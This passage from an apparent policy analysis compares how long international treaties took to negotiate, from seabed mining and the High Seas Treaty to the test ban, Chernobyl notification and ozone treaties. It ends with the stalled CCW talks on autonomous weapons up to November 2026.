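Those who think the seabed rules have become customary law note that almost every country took part in the negotiations and accepted that the seabed needed special rules. Even the industrialised countries that recognised one another's licences in the 1980s did not explicitly deny that the seabed was the common heritage of mankind. The United States also signed the 1994 agreement, which obliges it not to defeat that agreement's purpose. Those who disagree note that Part XI of the convention created a new system rather than stating existing practice, and that the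 United States stayed out of the convention specifically because of Part XI. A state that has consistently objected to a rule has a reasonable argument that custom does not bind it.

*Seabed Mining and the Fracturing of Ocean Governance*, from the Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a dilemma for the Authority. Finishing the code could attract investors and bring mining closer, but a long delay might encourage countries to act alone. The Metals Company's decision to turn to the American government after Nauru's deadline had passed gives some support to the second concern. That move was also possible because the United States was outside the convention and had never repealed its 1980 mining law. A finished code might have kept this company within the Authority's system, but it would not have stopped the American government from licensing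 others.

The company's exploration contracts still give the Authority some power over it. After the American application, the Authority asked its legal and technical commission to look into possible breaches by contractors. The Nauru subsidiary sued the Authority in June 2026, according to TerraDaily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*, and the Tongan subsidiary brought a similar case.

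On 18 July the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court created by the convention, ordered the Authority to give both subsidiaries the information they had requested and to treat them fairly during its inquiries. The chamber had held the power to hear such disputes since 1994 but had never used it before, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The same month, the Authority's council extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

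The Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed in July that it alone could regulate mining in the area. But they also discussed asking the chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). They remain divided on when to review the future code. Some delegates would hold the first review five years after the first mining contract, and others five years after commercial production starts, the Bulletin reports. These dates could be far apart if mining is delayed again.

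### The high-seas biodiversity agreement

The Law of the Sea Convention also left gaps in the protection of marine life. It required states to protect the marine environment but created no global procedure for setting up reserves on the high seas, the waters beyond every country's economic zone. It had no rules for sharing the benefits of genetic material from organisms living there, which companies might use to develop medicines and other products.

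The agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, often called the High Seas Treaty, covers both of these subjects, as well as environmental impact assessments and help for developing countries with training and technology. The table follows the history in *Four Treaties in One* (Bodansky, 2024).

| Period | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2011 | UN working group, meeting from 2006 | Agreement on a package of four subjects |
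| 2011–2015 | Further talks in the working group | Decision to prepare a binding agreement |
| 2016–2017 | Preparatory committee, four sessions | Modest progress, then a mandate for a conference |
| September 2018–August 2019 | Conference, sessions 1 to 3 | First full draft, after session 2 |
| September 2019–February 2022 | No formal sessions | Informal online meetings during the pandemic |
| March 2022–March 2023 | Sessions 4 and 5, then a resumed session 5 | Agreed text |
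| June 2023 | Formal adoption | Text open for signature from September |
| January 2026 | Entry into force | |

The General Assembly gave the conference its mandate in December 2017, thirteen years after it created the working group and about eleven years after the European Union first called for a new agreement. Negotiation took five and a half years, and ratification took two years and seven months. Preparation therefore took about three-fifths of the total time.

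Governments spent much of that preparation deciding whether they needed a treaty. The European Union, Australia and New Zealand were mainly interested in conservation, while developing countries wanted a share of the benefits from genetic resources. The 2011 package combined these aims, and Bodansky argues that agreement would have been impossible without it.

But the package offered nothing to governments that wanted no new treaty. The United States, Canada, Japan, Iceland and Russia thought that existing agreements were adequate, and some feared for the freedom of the high seas and the authority of regional fishing bodies. Overcoming this objection took another four years. The General Assembly then promised that the new agreement would not undermine existing organisations, which made it easier to start negotiating but limited what the treaty could achieve.

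The conference began slowly because it had no draft, much like the Law of the Sea conference in Caracas. Its president, Rena Lee of Singapore, had no authority to write one, so she circulated a list of questions for the first session and a set of options for the second. Delegates asked her for a full text only after that. Observers noticed that discussion became faster and more detailed once delegates had the text, and delegates started working on the four subjects in parallel. They could probably have saved most of a year by asking Lee for a text at the start, and more if the preparatory committee had produced a draft.

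The pandemic then stopped formal negotiations. More than two and a half years passed between the third and fourth sessions, nearly half of the negotiating time. The online meetings helped somewhat, as the tone was better when delegates returned in March 2022, but the delegates made only limited progress at that session. The original schedule was unrealistic even without the pandemic. Before the first session, Payne wrote in *Introduction to the Symposium on Governing High Seas Biodiversity* that there was money for four meetings over two years but that the negotiation would probably take considerably longer.

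The six sessions lasted about two weeks each, so delegates formally negotiated for roughly twelve weeks between September 2018 and March 2023. At the fifth session, Lee sent small groups away to solve particular problems. At the resumed session, the talks nearly collapsed, and some delegates flew home without knowing whether there would be a treaty. Those who stayed reached a deal after 36 hours of continuous negotiation.

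They managed this partly by leaving the hardest question open. Developing countries wanted genetic resources, like seabed minerals, to be part of the common heritage of mankind, while developed countries defended the freedom to collect and use them. The treaty lists both principles without explaining how to reconcile them. It provides for some sharing of benefits but leaves many details to later meetings of the parties. James Kraska, a contributor to Payne's symposium, had suggested in 2018 that such deliberate ambiguity might make agreement possible.

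The new agreement took a little over two years to reach the sixty ratifications it needed, while the 1982 convention took more than eleven to reach the same number. The new agreement's drafters left unsettled the kind of revenue dispute that kept industrialised countries away from Part XI. By early 2026 at least 85 states had ratified it, according to Dialogue Earth's *Battering of global cooperation clouds future of high seas treaty*.

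The parties to the treaty have not yet created any protected areas, and experts told Dialogue Earth that the first could easily take another three years. If the parties cannot reach consensus on an area, they can approve it by a three-quarters majority. This should help them avoid the kind of deadlock seen in the commission that protects marine life around Antarctica, where Russia and China have repeatedly used a consensus rule to block new protected areas. However, a state that objects to an area can opt out of its rules if it takes equivalent measures. The parties also need the cooperation of 17 regional bodies that already manage fishing on much of the high seas, and most of these bodies decide by consensus.

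## Treaties concluded within months

States appear to have negotiated three treaties much faster than those on mines or the oceans, but each followed years of earlier work. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. In 1986 governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after nine months of formal talks.

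### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, efforts to negotiate a ban began on 10 May 1955, when the Soviet Union included an end to testing in a broad disarmament plan. Public alarm had grown the year before, after an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the expected force and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

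The main dispute was about verification. Soviet leaders argued in 1956 that other countries would detect any nuclear explosion, so a ban needed no inspectors. President Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest weapons. In the summer of 1958 experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the experts expected the network to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five. But some underground tests would look like earthquakes, and only a visit to the site could show which had occurred.

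The three powers suspended their tests and began formal talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958. Within months, American officials announced new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to identify than the experts had thought. This angered the Soviet delegation, which suspected a diversion. The Americans had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but the work was so secret that no one discovered the error for several years.

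Negotiators came close to a deal in the spring of 1960. They agreed to ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend temporarily, and left the number of inspections to a summit in Paris. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the summit collapsed. The Geneva talks ended in January 1962 after 353 meetings, by the count in TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

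By early 1963 the two sides looked close on the number of inspections. The United States had reduced its demand from about twenty a year to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered two or three. But they also disagreed about the size of the area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams and what would justify a visit. Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. So a compromise on the number might not have been enough to reach an agreement.

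Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. Kennedy and Macmillan (1962) said in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, issued on 27 August, that countries could verify a ban on tests in the other three environments without on-site inspections. The same day, their governments gave the Geneva disarmament committee a full draft of such a treaty and a draft of a comprehensive ban. Eisenhower had already proposed a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan (1961) had offered in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* to stop atmospheric tests immediately.

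The Soviet Union rejected all these offers until 2 July 1963, when Khrushchev called for a ban limited to the three environments. His reasons are uncertain. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both sides more interested in an agreement, and Khrushchev admired a conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave on 10 June. The two countries had also exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev remarked in Moscow that there had been enough tests. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist movement, by getting as many countries as possible to join a treaty that China would refuse.

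The talks in Moscow opened on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately said that he would not accept a single inspection, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, and the Western side chose not to argue. Harriman handed over copies of the August 1962 draft, and the delegations worked through it article by article. Three days later, Harriman and Fisher reported in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* that a drafting committee had agreed on most of the article containing the ban. The American negotiators were prepared to drop an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions in return for a right to withdraw.

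Even fewer governments had to agree than took part in the talks. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, had instructions to accept whatever the Americans and Russians agreed on for a three-environment ban, according to *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963), a note to Harriman. The Soviet draft named France as an original party, but Khrushchev agreed to remove France because it was not at the talks. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but the negotiators left that for later discussion so it would not delay the test ban.

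The three governments initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October, when the three governments deposited their ratifications. If Kennedy's 10 June announcement of the Moscow meeting counts as the mandate, preparation took eight years and negotiation about six weeks. But the three governments had already agreed in 1958 to negotiate a test ban, and counting from then gives a little over three years of preparation and nearly five of negotiation. Counting from 1958 is fairer, because the Geneva talks produced the draft and showed which dispute the parties had to avoid.

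By accepting a limited ban, governments gave up considerable progress on arms control. Underground testing became routine, and the two superpowers kept developing new weapons. France and China never signed. China carried out 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, and France carried out 50 in the South Pacific. However, the three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, which Burr and Montford consider a significant success for public health. Waiting for a comprehensive ban would have meant much more fallout, since governments did not agree on one until 1996.

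### The early notification convention

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident two days later, after Swedish monitors detected radioactive material from it. On 21 May the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy, decided to convene experts to draft two agreements, one on reporting accidents and one on helping countries deal with them.

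Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The Agency's members adopted the conventions at a special session on 26 September. Negotiation took about eighteen weeks from mandate to adoption, and the expert meeting took less than four of them.

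Much of the content of the agreements predated the accident, although the Los Angeles Times (1986) described them as hurriedly drafted after it. In February 1982 the IAEA's board asked for a study of how countries could help one another in a nuclear emergency, according to the agency's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). The experts who met that June recommended that neighbouring countries agree in advance on which accidents to report and what information to exchange. Another group, with members from 19 countries including the Soviet Union, worked out the details in May 1984.

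The IAEA published the results in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. The guidelines advised countries to report an actual or potential release of radioactive material that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention uses almost the same test. In both documents, the information to be reported includes the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, monitoring results and any protective measures. The convention's drafters added a few items, such as the assumed cause and the expected behaviour of the release over time.

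The main change was a legal one, because the convention created a general duty where the guidelines had offered voluntary advice to neighbours that wanted to make their own arrangements. The four years of preparation since 1982 had therefore gone into technical work rather than arguing for a treaty, and experts had settled most of the technical questions before governments had to decide whether to bind themselves.

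The duty is narrow. After an accident that meets the test, a state must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and promptly give them the available information. It must also name a contact point reachable at any hour. The convention sets no standards for the design or operation of reactors, gives nobody a right to inspect them and does not make a state pay for damage abroad. When it joins, a state can also opt out of having disputes settled by arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

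Negotiators disagreed, among other things, about which accidents the convention should cover, and the chairman sent several rival proposals to the Agency's board. The final list covers reactors wherever they are, nuclear fuel, radioactive waste and certain uses of radioactive materials, but not nuclear weapons. States may report other accidents voluntarily. Leaving out weapons made the convention easier for the nuclear powers to accept, though an accident with a weapon could also send radioactive material across a border.

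The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Three consented on 26 September, the day it opened for signature, and it became binding on them on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Meeting such a low threshold is little evidence of wide acceptance, but participation later became broad. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

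### The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were rising into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) brought governments together in 1977 to plan further research. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries soon restricted CFCs in spray cans, but most other producers did not follow.

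In 1981 UNEP's governing council set up a working group to draft a framework convention. In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that the convention include limits on CFCs. The countries that had already restricted spray cans wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little at first because they had capacity to spare. Each side wanted a measure that would mainly affect the other, and neither gave way.

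The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits on any chemical. Its parties promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer. But governments also passed a resolution asking UNEP to continue work on a protocol, for adoption in 1987 if possible. Negotiators held two workshops in 1986 on the economics of CFCs and the options for controlling them, began formal talks that December and adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The protocol took two and a half years from the resolution, and the often-cited nine months cover only the formal talks.

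Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The "ozone hole" increased public concern, but in 1987 scientists did not yet agree on its cause. Negotiators relied mainly on models of gradual global ozone loss. About two weeks after governments adopted the protocol, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

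The economics made agreement easier. A few chemical companies, mainly in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, made most of the world's CFCs. Manufacturers had already found cheap alternatives for many spray cans. For refrigeration and other uses, DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers expected new rules at home, so they preferred international limits that would apply to their competitors too.

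The protocol required parties to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their use of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these substances could delay the controls for ten years.

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures gave governments a reason to join. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty within a year of its entry into force, and later restrictions covered products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would lose much of its export market. To enter into force, the protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The main consumers ratified quickly, and it entered into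 force on 1 January 1989.

The halving of CFCs was a compromise that would not have stopped ozone loss. Negotiators could accept it partly because the Montreal Protocol has an adjustment clause, which lets the parties tighten controls on chemicals already on its list without each government ratifying the change. A party proposes a stricter limit at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the limit by a two-thirds majority. Under the 1987 rule, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which protected the largest users. The new limit normally binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them.

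Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which is slower and binds only the states that ratify it. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties used the adjustment clause to turn the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and this took effect in March 1991. They also adopted an amendment that added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, but it did not enter into force until August 1992. In Copenhagen in 1992 they used the adjustment clause again to bring the CFC deadline for industrialised countries forward to the beginning of 1996.

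Ronald Reagan had objected to the provision for binding amendments in Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention, but in 1988 he ratified the Montreal Protocol, which also allowed binding changes. The protocol's parties could only tighten controls on chemicals that the Senate had already agreed to limit, whereas a review conference under Part XI could have redesigned the whole system of seabed mining.

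Negotiators saved time by postponing several other problems. The 1987 text included no dedicated fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes and no finished procedure for dealing with parties that broke the rules. China and India stayed out until after the London meeting, which created a fund. Their absence was less damaging than it might have been because both still used few CFCs per person, but their consumption was likely to grow.

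### Shock, parties, scope and earlier work

The table applies the same measures of delay to all three treaties. The alternative figures show how much depends on the starting point.

| Treaty | Preparation | Negotiation | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 8 years, or 3 if the 1958 talks count as negotiation | 6 weeks, or nearly 5 years | 11 weeks |
| Early notification convention | 4 years, spent on voluntary guidelines | 18 weeks | 1 month |
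| Montreal Protocol | 2 years from the 1983 proposal | 2½ years, including 9 months of formal talks | 15½ months |

A sudden shock explains the timing of the early notification convention better than that of the other treaties. The guidelines had been available for more than a year, but governments turned them into a treaty only after Chernobyl. The fallout from Bikini caused alarm nine years before the test ban, and the Cuban missile crisis did not end the argument over inspections. The ozone hole probably made governments more willing to act, but they had set their 1987 target before they knew about it. States agreed on the blinding-laser protocol without any disaster.

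The Moscow talks were easier because they had few essential parties, and two governments could settle almost everything. But the same three powers had met 353 times in Geneva without success. A small group is also not always necessary. 62 states agreed on the notification convention in less than four weeks, but it required little of them. The mine ban, which took fourteen months, also involved many governments, although they had accepted its aim in advance. In the ozone talks, the concentration of production probably mattered more than the number of delegations, because a few governments could regulate most of the industry.

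The test ban offers the clearest evidence that narrowing a treaty's scope speeds up agreement. The same governments had discussed the same weapons in earlier talks, and they reached agreement within weeks of dropping underground tests from the proposed ban. However, Western governments had been offering a narrower ban since 1959, so narrowing the scope worked only once the Soviet leadership preferred a limited ban to no treaty. Limiting the agenda is also not enough if it still includes the central dispute, as happened at the 1960 Law of the Sea conference.

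All three treaties drew on earlier technical work, and negotiators probably could not have finished so quickly without it. The Moscow delegations had a draft almost a year old, the Vienna experts had a tested definition of a reportable accident, and the ozone negotiators had a decade of research. Once the political obstacles had gone, this work let governments act within weeks or months, provided they were willing to leave the hardest questions for later. It did not remove those obstacles itself, as the years of argument over seismic monitoring show.

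## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly in the CCW, but they have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. In November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to write rules, which may or may not be binding.

According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person has to switch it on but probably won't know exactly who or what it will hit, or when and where. An ordinary armed drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a remote pilot chooses the target and fires.

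### How the subject came to the CCW

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in a report to the Human Rights Council whether it was inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. He recommended a temporary halt to developing and using such weapons, and a high-level panel to study them. That November the parties to the CCW accepted a French proposal to discuss the subject, according to *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a chronology from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty.

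The CCW was an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, describes it as the body that deals with weapons that violate the laws of war. Its parties included the main military powers and could add a protocol without writing a new treaty, as they had for blinding lasers. But the CCW worked by consensus, the rule that had prevented a ban on mines. Magnus Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that its last new protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003.

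### Expert meetings and General Assembly votes

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their 2016 review conference set up a formal group of governmental experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, which affirm, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

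By the next review conference, in December 2021, most parties wanted a binding agreement. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one, so the conference only asked the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recounts. The following March, Russia refused to approve the experts' agenda, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. Delegates lost two of their five days to this dispute and spent the other three in informal, closed sessions. In July most states wanted the group to meet for 20 days in 2023, but Russia and a few others objected.

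In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called for a binding treaty by 2026. The CCW parties responded in November with a more cautious mandate, asking the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). This let governments discuss the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would bind them.

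Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023, with 152 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024), an international campaign coalition. The second, in December 2024, received 166 votes and the third, in 2025, received 164. The United States voted for the first two but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting against the third, according to *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국*, an OhmyNews opinion piece by a writer who attended the Geneva talks. The 2024 resolution led to talks in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, where more than 95 states supported negotiating a binding agreement.

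Some states that wanted to move faster were important arms producers. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, known as the rolling text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists France, Germany and Italy among them, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel.

The CCW itself was barely functioning by then. The parties' annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Its Ugandan president said his nomination had depended on a shortened format, and delegations skipped the general debate. The experts still finished their work and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

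### Definitions, human control and verification

The chair of the expert group had proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" a target without intervention by a human user. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes whether to add "identify" as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has "identify, select, and engage". This definition probably covers fewer systems, because a weapon must do three things by itself instead of two. A government could argue that its weapon falls outside the rules because a person had already identified the targets.

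The final version also excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the time. Many drones in Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres, Mother Jones reports. If the pilot has chosen the target and the time, such a drone seems to fall outside the definition, even though software completes the attack.

Delegates also disagreed about how much control people must keep. Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and others supported a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase altogether, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called it subjective, and the United States said it was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. The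 American objection is serious, since a soldier who fires a long-range missile also has little control over who walks into its path. But the phrase was useful to its supporters because existing law does not make clear how much a person must know or decide before a machine attacks.

The text of September 2026 does not settle this dispute. It calls for a responsible human chain of command and for suitable limits on an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target. It also says that people should be able to switch a weapon off where feasible, and that armies should guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed to ban either autonomous weapons aimed at people or those whose behaviour users cannot predict, although the second ban had broad support. The Japanese newspaper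 日本時事新聞 reports these criticisms in its account of the conference documents, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Under any of these definitions, verification would be difficult. A pilot can fly a drone one day and let it choose its own targets the next, with no visible change to the aircraft, so inspecting the drone would reveal little about how an army uses it. Records of what a system did and why would help. Mexico's delegate welcomed wording on predictability, explainability and traceability for this reason, and wanted tests under conditions close to real combat, according to a United Nations transcript. According to OhmyNews, the United States wants governments to share good practice voluntarily and hold back whatever they consider secret for security or commercial reasons. States accepted weak checks on landmines too, but mines leave physical evidence in the ground,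 while the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person chose its target.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate was due to expire at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Two weeks earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had voted for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine, including China, abstained.

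Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a new protocol in one year. Their plan contained no specific prohibitions but would have built on the experts' text, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). They argued that delegates should deal with the remaining disagreements through negotiation instead of repeating the discussion. KPBS's *Killer robots* reports that the ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year, and that Guterres and Pope Leo supported its call. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, suggested allowing two years.

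The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding document. In its working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about ratification has some force, because governments often take a long time to join treaties. It is less persuasive given that even the first version of the document would not be ready until the end of 2029.

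The table, based on the comparison in 日本時事新聞, shows how the final decision relates to these proposals.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | "Instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

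Russia delayed discussion of all this by blocking the agenda on the first day. It objected to speeches from observers, who included the European Union, the ICRC and campaign groups. OhmyNews reports that Russia's main complaint was about the EU, which it accused of using its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, decided that observers would speak only after all the states and that the UN would not broadcast the meeting, but the dispute still forced the conference to cancel some formal sessions. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and it did not review how the convention works, which is its main regular task.

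On the last night, delegates argued for hours over a handful of words. Russia would not accept "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), so under the agreed text the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Thöni announced the result after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had been filibustering while the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept, according to *Banner Brief*, Banner and Backbone's digest of press reports. But the United States also gained a good deal from the compromise, which left the instrument's legal status open and allowed only ten meeting days a year.

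The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. Their report must recommend a legal form for the document, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since the experts also work by consensus, any state can block that recommendation. They will have 20 days of formal meetings over two years, while the seven states wanted 25 days in 2027 alone.

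Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", in a Reuters report carried by The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Campaigners were harsher, and one told NPR it was a "nothing burger".

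The talks have advanced somewhat since 2021, when the experts' task was to consider "possible measures". Their task became the elements of an instrument in 2023, and it is now the instrument itself. But the new decision only partly meets the definition of a mandate, because it sets a forum and a date but doesn't specify whether governments are writing a treaty. The next two years will look in retrospect like a negotiation if governments adopt a protocol in 2028; otherwise, the preparation time will have reached fifteen years.

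### What changed in warfare

When Heyns wrote his report, the debate was mostly about future weapons. The ICRC now says that autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading quickly. NPR reported more cautiously from the conference that humans remain in control for now, though sometimes very remotely. The two accounts may differ partly because they define autonomous weapons differently, since many current systems automate only some steps of an attack.

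Mother Jones cites a UN finding that drones caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties recorded in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous. The figure is evidence of how common drones have become, but not of how many chose their own targets. Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and the American military has used AI tools in its war with Iran. Identifying targets with AI is different from letting a machine attack them, although a commander who quickly approves a long list may exercise little judgment.

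These developments have made a treaty more urgent and probably harder to conclude. Governments banned blinding lasers before they had stocks to protect, but armies have already used partly autonomous systems in operations and expect to need better ones. Opponents of a ban also make a humanitarian argument. In 2022, Russia, India and the United States claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that machines cannot panic, and Cuba's delegate replied that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing.

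### Whether to leave the CCW

In 2022, Human Rights Watch urged governments to negotiate outside forums that require consensus. It argued that earlier treaties negotiated this way had succeeded because participants shared an aim, could vote, set deadlines and welcomed outside organisations. A group of states could organise its own conference, as Canada had for landmines and Norway had for cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

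The supporters of a treaty would have enough votes for either method, but the 163 votes of October 2026 overstate how many states would follow them. That resolution asked the CCW to negotiate and did not propose leaving it. It also called for an "instrument", which can mean a non-binding document. South Korea voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution and then supported a non-binding text in Geneva, according to OhmyNews. The roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules at the conference are a better guide to support for a treaty, though some of them might still hesitate to go ahead without the large military powers.

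The main objection is that a treaty would not restrain states that stay out of it. The American delegation warned that a binding agreement that only some countries joined would fragment the rules. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if all relevant states took part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞, which finds this position reasonable, points out that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons supports the objection, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

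Staying in the CCW would not necessarily solve this problem, because its protocols bind only the states that accept them. In May 2026, even the uncontroversial laser protocol bound only 111 of the convention's 128 parties. Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then decline to ratify it. Consensus makes broad participation more likely, but it does so by giving the most reluctant governments control over a treaty's contents, and the experts' text has already lost the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

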